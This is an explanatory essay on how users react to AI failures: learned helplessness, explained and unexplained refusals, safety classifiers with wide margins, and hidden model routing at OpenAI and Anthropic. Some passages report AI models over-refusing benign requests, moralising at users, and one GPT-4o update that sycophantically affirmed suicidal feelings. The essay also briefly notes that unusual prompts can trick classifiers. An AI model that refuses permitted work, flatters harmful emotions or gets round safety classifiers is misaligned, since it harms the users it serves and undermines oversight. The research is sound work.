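Designers of AI products expect some users to react as the theory predicts. In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025), product teams looked for problems in their own software by imagining a user called Abi, who has little confidence with technology. One team predicted that a confusing display would lead this imaginary user to think she had clicked the wrong thing and to abandon the system.

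In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025) surveyed 62 software engineers in industry and universities, nearly all of whom were familiar with language models. Thirteen (21%) said their motivation to complete a task fell when the assistant failed, 48 (77%) said it did not change, and one said it rose. After an unexpected answer, 41 typically changed the prompt and tried again, while two did nothing.

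The engineers who felt angry mostly blamed the model, while those who felt disappointed, sad or guilty often blamed themselves for failing to write the right prompt. According to the 1978 theory, people who blame themselves for a bad prompt would have lower self-esteem but still be willing to try again. The survey is compatible with this, but Martinez Montes and Khojah did not report whether the engineers who blamed themselves were also the ones who lost motivation.

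Some of the 13 did give up, either on the assistant or on the whole task. One engineer wrote, "Eventually I give up", but also reported low expectations of language models and therefore not feeling very frustrated, which sounds more like a considered judgment than helplessness. Another got stuck in loops of invented answers and then solved the problem without the assistant. A helpless person wouldn't switch to another method, which is a reasonable response to a tool that isn't working.

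Engineers are probably hard to discourage, since they can often do the work themselves or look up the answer. A beginner using an assistant to understand a tax form has fewer alternatives. The survey also relied on people's descriptions of how they react, and anyone who had given up on AI entirely would have little reason to answer it. The survey is therefore good evidence that most experienced users keep going, but weak evidence about everyone else.

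### Giving up after help that worked

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that measured giving up directly, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems and could skip any of them. Their pay did not depend on their answers. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

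The second experiment repeated the first with a fairer comparison. In the first, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed weak students from the group without AI but kept weak students who had copied the AI's answers. The third experiment used reading comprehension. The table shows results for the last three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help |
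|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

In the improved fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance, but the difference in solving was not. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped the most, leaving out 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the assistant, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

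These results are not evidence of learned helplessness, because the participants had not learned that their actions were useless. They had learned that asking the assistant worked every time. When it was no longer available, some of them gave up on doing fractions by themselves, not on prompting. In the first experiment, the people without AI solved fewer of the early problems but skipped fewer of the final ones. If failure alone taught people to give up, we would expect them to have skipped more.

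Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Instant answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who let the assistant do the work also miss the chance to find out what they can do themselves. Both explanations describe dependence on help that works. *Authorship Drift* (2026) similarly found that as people wrote with a language model, their trust in it rose while their confidence in their own ability fell.

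Some of the drop in performance may not reflect any change in the person. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that people often do worse when they lose a useful tool, and that this alone doesn't show that using it harmed them. The comparison with people who never had the assistant helps address this problem, but Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so the effect could be gone by the next day.

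A user can be both dependent and discouraged, but the two problems have different remedies. A user who relies on the assistant's good answers may need more practice without it, while one who has decided that prompting is hopeless needs to see a change to their own prompt work.

### How to test for helplessness

No published experiment seems to have tested whether failures that users can't control make them give up on an assistant that would now help them. The older experiments provide most of the design for such a test.

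Researchers could ask participants to question an assistant about contracts, with software marking each answer right or wrong so that nobody overlooks a failure. In one group, the answer would be right whenever the prompt contained a necessary fact. Each person in a second group would be paired with someone in the first and get the same sequence of right and wrong answers, whatever they typed. To keep the answers believable, a model could write a correct and an incorrect reply to each prompt, and the software would show whichever the sequence required. A third group would spend the time on something unrelated.

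The researchers would then need to ask participants to explain their failures in their own words, with a question that doesn't suggest a culprit. Participants could then rate whether the cause would still be there next week, whether it would affect other tasks, and whether other people would have had the same trouble. Ratings alone can't show that an explanation made someone quit, since people who are already discouraged may choose gloomier explanations. The researchers could therefore give some participants an explanation at random, such as "this model can't do this task" or "no current model can do this task". Both blame the technology, but the second is more global. Abramson and colleagues warn that earlier experiments often changed two dimensions at once.

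Finally, everyone would get a new task and an ordinary assistant that responds to better prompts. The researchers would first check that similar people can solve the task by improving their prompts. They would then count how many times each participant tries. They would also record separately whether participants abandon the assistant or the whole task, because someone who switches to a search engine has not given up. They should repeat the test a week later with participants who have not yet tried the new task, since the dogs' helplessness often faded within two days.

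Learned helplessness predicts that the people who had no control will try less than both other groups. If people who saw failures try less even when they had control, then failure itself is discouraging and control makes little difference. The experiment would have to be large. In Liu and colleagues' improved fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was only a tenth of a standard deviation. An 80% chance of detecting even a difference twice that size would require about 390 people in each group.

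## Refusals and how users react to explained and unexplained ones

Users notice a refusal more easily than a date missing from a table, but they may still struggle to tell what caused it. Several parts of an assistant can turn down a request, often in the same words, such as "I can't help with that." The assistant may give a reason, but it can be vague or wrong.

### Four sources of refusal

Companies train models to decline dangerous requests. These models write refusals the same way they write any other answer, so they may refuse a request on one run and fulfil it on the next. A safety classifier can also stop a model from answering, whatever the model would have written. An assistant may also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, because it lacks an ability, such as viewing images, or doesn't know the answer.

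*Cannot or Should Not?*, a study of refusals in training data and in models' answers, notes that earlier research often covered only requests a model should not fulfil, not those it cannot. Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Saying No*, likewise argue for looking beyond unsafe requests. For example, if a user asks for comments on an attached letter but forgets to attach it, the assistant should say the letter is missing instead of inventing comments.

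| Source of the refusal | Example | What could help someone with a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model mistakes a remark about drinking for a request for medical advice | Stating the request more clearly |
| A safety classifier | The classifier stops an answer about snake venom | A different model, or a company's access programme for professionals |
| A missing ability | The assistant can't view the pictures a student wants to compare | A product that can view them |
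| A lack of knowledge | The model has no reliable information about a small local firm | Supplying a document, or a web search |

All four can produce the sentence "I can't help with that", because "can't" may mean either that the assistant is unable to help or that it isn't allowed to. The remark about drinking is a real case from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who use assistants for mental health support. A man mentioned that one drink now made him tired, though several had not when he was young. The assistant replied, "I'm not able to give medical advice." He had not asked for any, and "not able" made a restriction sound like an inability.

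A program can often distinguish between these refusals. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a classifier block comes with a machine-readable label, "refusal", but users see only what the product's developers choose to display.

### Harmless requests that a company blocks on purpose

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers that guard against the use of Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, in cyberattacks. Because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and people can trick them with unusual prompts, Anthropic sets them to block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and some that "we know are likely benign". It calls this last group the safety margin.

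Most tricks that get past a classifier unlock only a narrow kind of answer, and if the classifier's margin is wide, that answer will probably be harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. A classifier it added later in June flags harmless requests even more often during routine coding.

Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous. With a narrow safety margin, the classifier catches 90 of them and also blocks 1,000 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it catches 99 and blocks 20,000 harmless requests. The wider margin cuts the number of missed dangerous requests from ten to one, but more than 99% of blocked requests are now harmless, so a blocked user has almost no reason to think their request was dangerous.

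The margin affects only a few subjects, so the 1978 theory of helplessness predicts that users who understand this will stop asking that model about those subjects but keep using it for everything else. Users who don't know about the margin may settle on a more discouraging explanation for a refusal.

Companies sometimes revise their safeguards to block fewer harmless questions. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update on August 7. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, describing harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab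 results and schoolwork should now get through far more often.

Fable 5 still does not answer many requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can be used to develop medicines or weapons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A chemist working on a similar drug could have a good purpose and still get blocked, however well they worded the request.

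Suppose someone asked about a blood test in July, got blocked, and tried several new wordings before getting an answer on August 8. They would naturally credit the last wording, much as the users in the earlier example credited a promised tip. Moving to a newer model can have the opposite effect, leading users to blame their wording for a new block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5 because it is more capable. A virology question that Opus 5 answers directly may therefore trigger a classifier on Opus 5.5.

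Companies do not always announce changes in what their models refuse. To detect such changes, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat passages from a fixed collection of Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. Refusal rates were low, from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, but some rose without notice. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 started refusing passages about abortion medication in early September. The researchers note that both changes coincided with political events but do not claim to know the cause. Because the collection was fixed, new wording on the user's side could not explain the changes.

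### Blocks caused by text the user did not type

Text that someone else wrote can also get a user blocked. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, notes from earlier chats, and material from connected services such as email.

Suppose the manager asks, "When can we cancel this contract?" and attaches an agreement with a supplier of laboratory chemicals. An appendix on each product's toxicity triggers a classifier. She sees her short question and a notice about a biology safeguard. If she assumes that "cancel" sounded threatening, she may try "end" or "terminate" with the appendix still attached.

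The help page warns that "a block can be triggered by content you didn't type". It also tells users that editing their previous message before retrying often helps. This may be true on average, but someone who reads only that advice will look for the fault in their own wording. The page also invites users to report a block that seems unrelated to the restricted subjects. Unlike another rewording, a report gives the company information it can use to fix the classifier.

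A refusal can mislead users even when it gives a specific reason. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested AI tools on interactive story design. Fable 5's safeguards blocked four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content" and applied the same label over several attempts. OpenAI's image generator refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital.

The "cyber" label correctly identified which safeguard had acted, but it misdescribed what the researchers had asked for. Professional testers could see that the label was absurd, but a less confident user might conclude that they had unknowingly asked for something forbidden.

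### A taxonomy from the study of language in use

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify refusals by how they affect the person asking. They draw on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, and especially on the idea of "face", the self-image a person claims in front of others. Saying no threatens the other person's face, so people usually soften a refusal with an apology, a hedge or an excuse.

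Their taxonomy has three layers. The first records whether the model actually fulfilled the request fully, partly or not at all, because a model may announce a refusal and then answer anyway. The second records the reason the model gave for not complying. The third covers how the model expressed the refusal. It separates direct refusals from those the user has to infer, and lists 11 features that may accompany them, such as an apology, sympathy, moral criticism or an offer of other help.

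The second layer matters most for attribution because each kind of reason assigns responsibility differently. Li and colleagues gave 16 models the same 200 harmful requests and used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 responses. GPT-5.5 identified the same reason as human classifiers for 94% of a sample of refusals. The wordings in the table are invented examples.

| Reason given | Possible wording | Where it puts responsibility | Share of refusals |
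|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Nowhere in particular | 23% |
| Inability | "I don't have access to that." | The assistant | 1% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow this." | The company's rules | 6% |
| Ethics | "That would harm someone." | The request, and so the user | 70% |

Newer models mostly gave ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its refusals. The older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in over 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. None of the 16 models hedged. They offered an alternative in 55% of refusals and actually provided one in 39%. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, similarly found that chatbots tended to raise the moral stakes even after an apologetic opening.

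A safety system had labelled all 200 requests unsafe, which probably explains why inability was so rare. An ethical objection is reasonable when somebody asks how to injure a person, but it is unfair when the model has misread an innocent question, and it encourages self-blame because it treats the asking as the problem. The tone can also be wrong for the user's situation. In about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm, the models described the request or its purpose as wrong, although people who feel suicidal often already feel ashamed.

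The taxonomy classifies refusals by what the user reads, which may not reveal the cause. A refusal that comes from training may cite ethics, cite policy or give no reason. The researchers did not classify another 2% of cases, in which a filter blocked the request and returned only an error, because the model had not written the error. They also did not ask users how they interpreted the wording of refusals, so its effect on blame remains a prediction.

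### Experiments on refusal styles

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of refusal styles. It covers four styles in each of two studies, one on requests beyond the model's technical abilities and one on requests that a policy ruled out. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating, and rated them as less useful, appropriate and relevant than refusals that gave information or redirected them. Brief refusals were unpopular in both studies, so people seem to dislike them whether the model lacks an ability or a rule forbids the request.

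*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a user's motive changes how they react to refusals. Each of 480 participants rated eight responses. Before each one, they read a question and a motive to imagine having. For example, the question might be a request for classic jokes, which the participant wanted either for a light-hearted book (the innocent motive) or to rework into something offensive (the malicious motive).

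The response then took one of five forms: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of related information, a partial answer, or a full answer. Participants rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

The user's motive made almost no difference. How well the response matched participants' expectations mattered most, and they liked full answers best even when they were playing someone malicious. Partial answers were the best alternative. Zheng and colleagues report that partial help cut negative perceptions by over 50%. This means that partial answers lowered positive ratings, relative to full answers, by less than half as much as flat refusals did, not that half as many people were unhappy. Refusals that gave a reason ranked between partial answers and flat refusals, slightly ahead of refusals that offered related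 information.

The researchers designed the partial answers to appear cooperative while being "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and to contain no statement of refusal. Participants still rated them as more transparent than a flat refusal, even though a flat refusal makes clear that the assistant is declining. Someone who gets a vague answer in everyday use will probably assume that their question was vague and add more detail. The best-liked type of refusal could therefore cause the most pointless rewording. The experiment could not detect this, because participants saw one reply to each question and could not respond.

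Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals unrelated to safety. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions, on subjects such as health and law, each with an answer that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated in advance. Some answers were correct, and the researchers had asked the models to make others false. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. Half of the groups with refusals saw only "I'm unable to answer that question." The other half also saw a short reason, either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

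| Refusals among 18 answers | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 | 0.68, statistically significant |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.18, not significant |

The reason helped more when refusals were rare, and a direct test confirmed the difference between the two effects. People who saw four refusals read each reason twice, so the wording may have started to seem formulaic, though Nahar and colleagues did not test why the benefit shrank. Even the highest of these ratings was below 2 out of 5. Averaged over all 18 answers, satisfaction was slightly lower among people who saw two explained refusals (3.21) than among people who saw none (3.38).

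Participants also found false answers more satisfying than refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale. When an assistant sometimes refused, they did not rate its other answers as more accurate. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty were worse at telling true answers from false ones, and they thought less of assistants that refused.

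The dissatisfaction was mostly with the individual refusals. Participants' ratings of the assistant as a whole did not differ reliably across the five groups. A few refusals may have affected their overall opinion so little because participants had not chosen the questions and nothing depended on the answers.

The reasons in this experiment were also made up. The researchers assigned "insufficient information" or "conflicting information" to each refusal, and they warn readers not to treat either as a report of what had happened inside the model. Satisfaction still rose, so an explanation can please people without telling them anything true about the cause. Zheng and colleagues' partial answers also pleased people while hiding the refusal, so higher satisfaction is a poor guide to whether users understand what happened.

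None of the three studies shows whether an explanation stops people from blaming themselves. To find out, researchers would need to ask participants what they thought had caused the refusal and compare their answers with the real cause. They would also need to let participants continue the conversation, then count how often participants reworded a request that the assistant would refuse in any wording.

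### How users explain refusals to themselves

Tang and colleagues come closest to asking users why an assistant refused them. In August 2025, they surveyed 32 people who used assistants for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had been refused by an assistant. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

The users often read a refusal as a judgment on whether they had done something wrong. One woman, who had been confiding in ChatGPT after a parent's death, felt shame the first time it refused to discuss something. Another user felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help with an online argument, despite knowing it was only a machine with safety rules. A third, who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance, blamed the company for refusals that she thought reflected "Western normative frameworks" and a misunderstanding of her religious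 practice.

The woman who had felt shame still preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, which she called "camouflage". With a blunt refusal, she explained, "you understand something you said is tripping the system". Users can see from such a refusal that something intervened, but not what. The cause is often something they said, but the classifiers on Anthropic's recent models also react to files and search results.

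She also liked a message from the companion app Replika: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." It blames the assistant, which probably spares the user some shame. But if the company has a rule against the topic, the message gives the wrong cause and implies that trying again in a few weeks might work.

The professionals rated refusals as somewhat more helpful than the users did, but one professional thought that a person who already felt hopeless would take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". In the terms of the previous section, this is an internal and global explanation, and nothing in an unexplained refusal contradicts it. Six interviews are too few to show how common such reactions are, and people seeking emotional support have more reason than most to take a refusal personally.

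People who complain in public mostly blame the company. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romantic relationships with AI companions, found that when a companion's replies became shorter or shallower, users often suspected a new model or stricter censorship. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) collected comments on OpenAI's video app Sora, in which people asked "Why is this flagged?" and complained that the app was blocking something it had allowed the day before. The researchers concluded that many of these users accepted moderation but objected to its secrecy.

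Forum users can compare experiences, which gives them the evidence of consensus that Kelley's model requires. If twenty people report the same refusal on the same day, none of them is likely to suspect their own phrasing. But people who feel ashamed of a request are less likely to post about it, so forums probably make self-blame look rarer than it is.

### What users do after a refusal

Logs of real conversations show what users did after a refusal, but not what they were thinking. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness of language models as a natural experiment. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so comparing what users do afterwards gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. Kireyev studied 15 models in two large public collections of conversations. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to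 17 percentage points less likely to re-engage. The others showed no clear effect.

For one model, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, which Kireyev traced to persistent users who kept retrying the request. A company that looked only at whether people kept typing could mistake these retries for satisfaction, when the users may have been stuck.

Some users resend a refused prompt without rewording it. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) studied people who asked chatbots for stories. Among prompts on sensitive subjects, 17% of those sent after a refusal repeated the earlier text, compared with 8% of those sent after other responses. These users may have thought the refusal was due to chance, or they may have been annoyed.

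Rewording is sometimes the right response to a refusal. In a case from *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a student pasted in an interview question about why "you" are qualified for a job in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student asked how to answer the question instead and got an outline, then a sample answer. ChatGPT had misread the request, and because it gave a reason, the student could see the mistake and correct it. Another student wanted two pages of a colouring book compared, learned that ChatGPT could not see the images, insulted it and left. Rewording would not have helped, so leaving was reasonable.

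These reasons were useful because they were specific and, as far as the students could tell, true. The study found that such stated limitations were the only kind of ChatGPT behaviour students could easily recognise. When a classifier blocks a request because of a contract's appendix, the user has no similar clue to the cause unless the notice mentions the attachment.

### Explanations for removed posts

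Research on social media has gone further in measuring whether explanations change what people do. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators and automated tools remove posts that break a community's rules. It compared people who received an explanation for a removal with people who did not, tracking whether they posted again and whether moderators removed their later posts too. Those who received explanations had lower odds of another removal, which suggests that they had learned the rules.

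In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed users whose posts had been removed. Those who had received an explanation, or had read the community's guidelines, were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. Thirty-seven percent of participants did not understand why their post had been removed.

Both studies compared people who happened to receive explanations with people who did not. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules or friendlier members, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports an experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect. Users who saw guidance about the rules while drafting a post had 34.9% fewer posts removed by Reddit's automated moderator than users who did not. Removals by human moderators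 did not fall, possibly because they apply rules that are harder to put into an automatic message.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and found that detailed explanations that worked for routine violations could backfire for serious ones. Users also complied more after removals by bots than after removals by humans, so an automated explanation need not be less effective.

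Post removals are only partly comparable to assistants' refusals. Most people whose posts are removed have broken a rule that they can learn, such as a ban on advertising, and an explanation shows them what to change. The same is true of the student with the interview question. But a user whose request is refused only because the assistant leaves a safety margin has broken no rule, and there may be nothing in the prompt to correct. An explanation could help that user most by keeping them from rewriting an acceptable request.

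## Hidden model switches, weakened answers and product changes

Unlike a refusal, an answer from a weaker model may look complete and confident even though it is worse than usual. Companies can change an answer without users seeing the change by having another model write it, making the chosen model less effective, or changing the product layer around the model.

| Mechanism | What the user sends | What happens out of sight | What the user sees |
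|---|---|---|---|
| Model switch | A request meant for one model | Another model answers it | An ordinary answer, perhaps in a different tone or at a different speed |
| Weakened answer | A request on a restricted subject | The company alters the request or the model's workings so that the model helps less | An ordinary answer from the chosen model |
| Product change | The same kind of request as last week | New settings, hidden instructions or faulty software affect the answer | An ordinary answer, perhaps shorter or more forgetful |

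A company can tell users about such a change in advance in a product document, or at the moment it affects a request. Users who are warned in advance know that the change might explain a bad answer, but they still can't tell whether it explains the one in front of them.

### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT ran several models under that name, though many users took it for a single model. Some of the models were fast and cheap to run, while others, called reasoning models, worked through a problem at length before answering. A program called a router read each request and chose which model would answer it.

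*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had disclosed the router in its launch post and named the different models in the system card, which sets out a new model's abilities and safety tests. Altman had presented the router to journalists as a replacement for ChatGPT's old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess".

If a user asks ChatGPT to compare two pension plans and the router classifies the question as easy, a fast model answers within seconds and may miss a condition that a reasoning model would have caught. Whichever model answers, the user knows only that it was GPT-5. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded a company that sells AI software, told Goldman that routing "feels like magic" when it works and "feels broken" when it doesn't. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, suspected but could not confirm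 that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, which could make an answer contradict itself.

A router also makes prompts harder to judge, because the wording can affect which model answers. Suppose a fast model succeeds at some task 40% of the time and a reasoning model 90%, however the user words the request. The router sends 30% of short requests for this task to the reasoning model, and 60% of longer ones. Short requests will then succeed 55% of the time and longer ones 70%. The longer requests succeed more often only because more of them go to the reasoning model, but a user who notices the difference may think that a model answers better when given a longer request.

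After the launch, developers complained of worse performance, and other users missed the older models. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Some of the bad answers in those first days therefore probably came from requests sent to the wrong model.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers paying $5 a month. Their requests then went to GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast and cheap model, unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. In the invented example, both kinds of request would now succeed 40% of the time, so a user who had learned to write longer prompts would find that doing so no longer helped.

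The Decoder, relaying a WIRED report, says OpenAI removed the router quietly. OpenAI told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat. A source familiar with the decision said the router had reduced daily use because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Cost may also have mattered. According to Altman, the router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%. Most free users therefore probably lost little, and those who did lose something had mostly never chosen a reasoning model themselves. The Decoder adds that most users don't know ChatGPT has different models, so they would have had little reason to suspect the router when answers to hard questions got worse.

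### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, OpenAI began using routing for safety as well. Suppose a user selects GPT-4o, asks for help with a funeral speech and mentions sleeping badly. ChatGPT may pass that message to a stricter model and return to GPT-4o for the next one, so the user sees one reply that sounds more guarded than the others.

OpenAI had described this kind of routing in a blog post earlier that month, as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". After users complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it applied more widely, to "sensitive or emotional topics". The Decoder reports that ChatGPT did not notify users of a switch and, according to Turley, would reveal it only if they asked. A user called Lex tested the system and found that even harmless personal messages often triggered a switch. Someone who had read the original post and was not in distress might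 therefore not have suspected that an everyday message had been rerouted.

Users who don't suspect a switch won't ask about one, and those who ask may not find out whether one happened. ChatGPT chose a model separately for each message, so the model that answered the question might not be the one that had written the odd reply. Lex also found that questions about the model's own persona or awareness triggered a switch, so asking might have caused one.

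OpenAI had a serious reason for the routing. That spring, it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model so agreeable that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. But many paying subscribers were furious, Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. They could not turn the routing off, and one complained that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater".

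These subscribers had chosen a model and knew its style, so they could compare the new replies with it. Someone who has never chosen a model might instead take a colder reply as a reaction to what they had just confided. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed interpreted refusals that way.

The December rollback also ended this safety routing for free users and $5 subscribers. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now matched or outperformed the reasoning models on most of its safety tests. A user could therefore send the same sad message in August, October and January and get replies from different models.

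### The GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has the same name as the much older model that the beginning programmers used. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released a new model for the agent, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cybersecurity, a precaution OpenAI took because it could not rule out that the model could automate serious attacks.

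OpenAI disclosed a good deal in advance. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) warned that some requests with a raised cyber risk "may be automatically routed" to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, warned that while OpenAI adjusted its safeguards, they might affect developers doing security work. It also introduced a programme that let such developers verify their identity and get fuller access.

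According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a request or answer concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model rates how dangerous the material is, and OpenAI can then send the traffic to a weaker model. The company set this monitoring to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, and acknowledged that it would sometimes block low-risk use by accident.

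The system card also reports a test of the second model on deliberately difficult cases. Only 37.1% of the user prompts that the model flagged belonged to the restricted categories. Ordinary traffic contains a different mix of requests, so the test can't show how many of the developers OpenAI rerouted were doing harmless work.

In the announcement, OpenAI didn't promise to notify users when it rerouted their requests. It invited anyone who thought the system had misclassified them to report the error, but users would first have to notice the rerouting.

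In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, a subscriber describes noticing a model switch on February 12. They had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning, but in the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and its answers felt different. The subscriber turned on the program's detailed logs and saw GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered.

This person could compare the afternoon's work with the morning's and knew how to read the logs. Slowness alone is weak evidence of a switch. On launch day, in a thread on OpenAI's forum also called *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and hoped that heavy demand was the cause, which it may well have been.

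A bug made OpenAI's system flag and reroute some users who had done nothing suspicious. OpenAI appears to have fixed the bug, but a user later complained in the *Ask HN* thread that the rerouting had returned, even though they had verified their identity.

OpenAI then said it planned to tell people in every version of Codex when it was rerouting them, and to link to the identity check, according to a statement that a user relayed in the forum thread. *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of the public record of changes to Codex's code, shows an engineer adding a "model reroute notification" on February 17. The engineer made it general enough to cover other reasons for a switch later, such as managing capacity. If it were used that way, users told only that a switch had occurred would not know whether their request had looked dangerous or the servers were busy.

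Notices can also be wrong. Later the same day, the engineer changed how Codex detects a switch, to make false alarms less likely. A developer who saw a false warning could blame a switch to a weaker model for a mistake that GPT-5.3-Codex made because of the prompt.

In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a personal blog post, Vaughan (2026) reports that by late April Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from an account until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. Vaughan cites a user whom the system flagged during routine interface work, with no prompts about security. Another message Vaughan quotes mentioned "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses, but not a weaker model.

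Rerouting a whole account is especially likely to make users blame themselves if they miss the notice. Suppose a developer asks for help with a web page layout and gets a poor answer because something they asked last week caused their account to be rerouted. Their other tasks go badly too, while colleagues do well with the same requests. Kelley's covariation model predicts that people will attribute this pattern to the person. The developer may therefore conclude that they are bad at prompting, even though the cause is the rerouting of their account.

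Rewording the current prompt can't remove a restriction on the account. OpenAI makes a similar point on a help page for GPT-5.6, a later group of models, saying that "changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed", though it also suggests narrowing a permitted request and trying again.

For these models, Codex displays a message while it runs an extra safety check. The user can wait for the result or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI promises that Codex won't silently switch models "through this control". That promise covers the retry button but not every possible kind of routing. After many risky requests, the checks may temporarily run on everything a person sends. Once GPT-5.6 reaches ChatGPT, activity there can trigger checks in Codex, and vice versa.

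### Claude Fable 5's invisible limits

A company can also weaken an answer without changing the model. Anthropic announced a safeguard of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. For cybersecurity and biology, a fallback passed blocked requests to another model and told the user. The system card described different treatment for requests about developing frontier (the most advanced) language models, such as building the computer systems that train them or designing the chips they run on.

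Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and no other model would take over. Anthropic would instead limit Fable 5's effectiveness, and it listed three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model reads it, as GPT-4 did to the image prompts in Jahani and colleagues' experiment.
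- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour, while leaving most of the model as it was.

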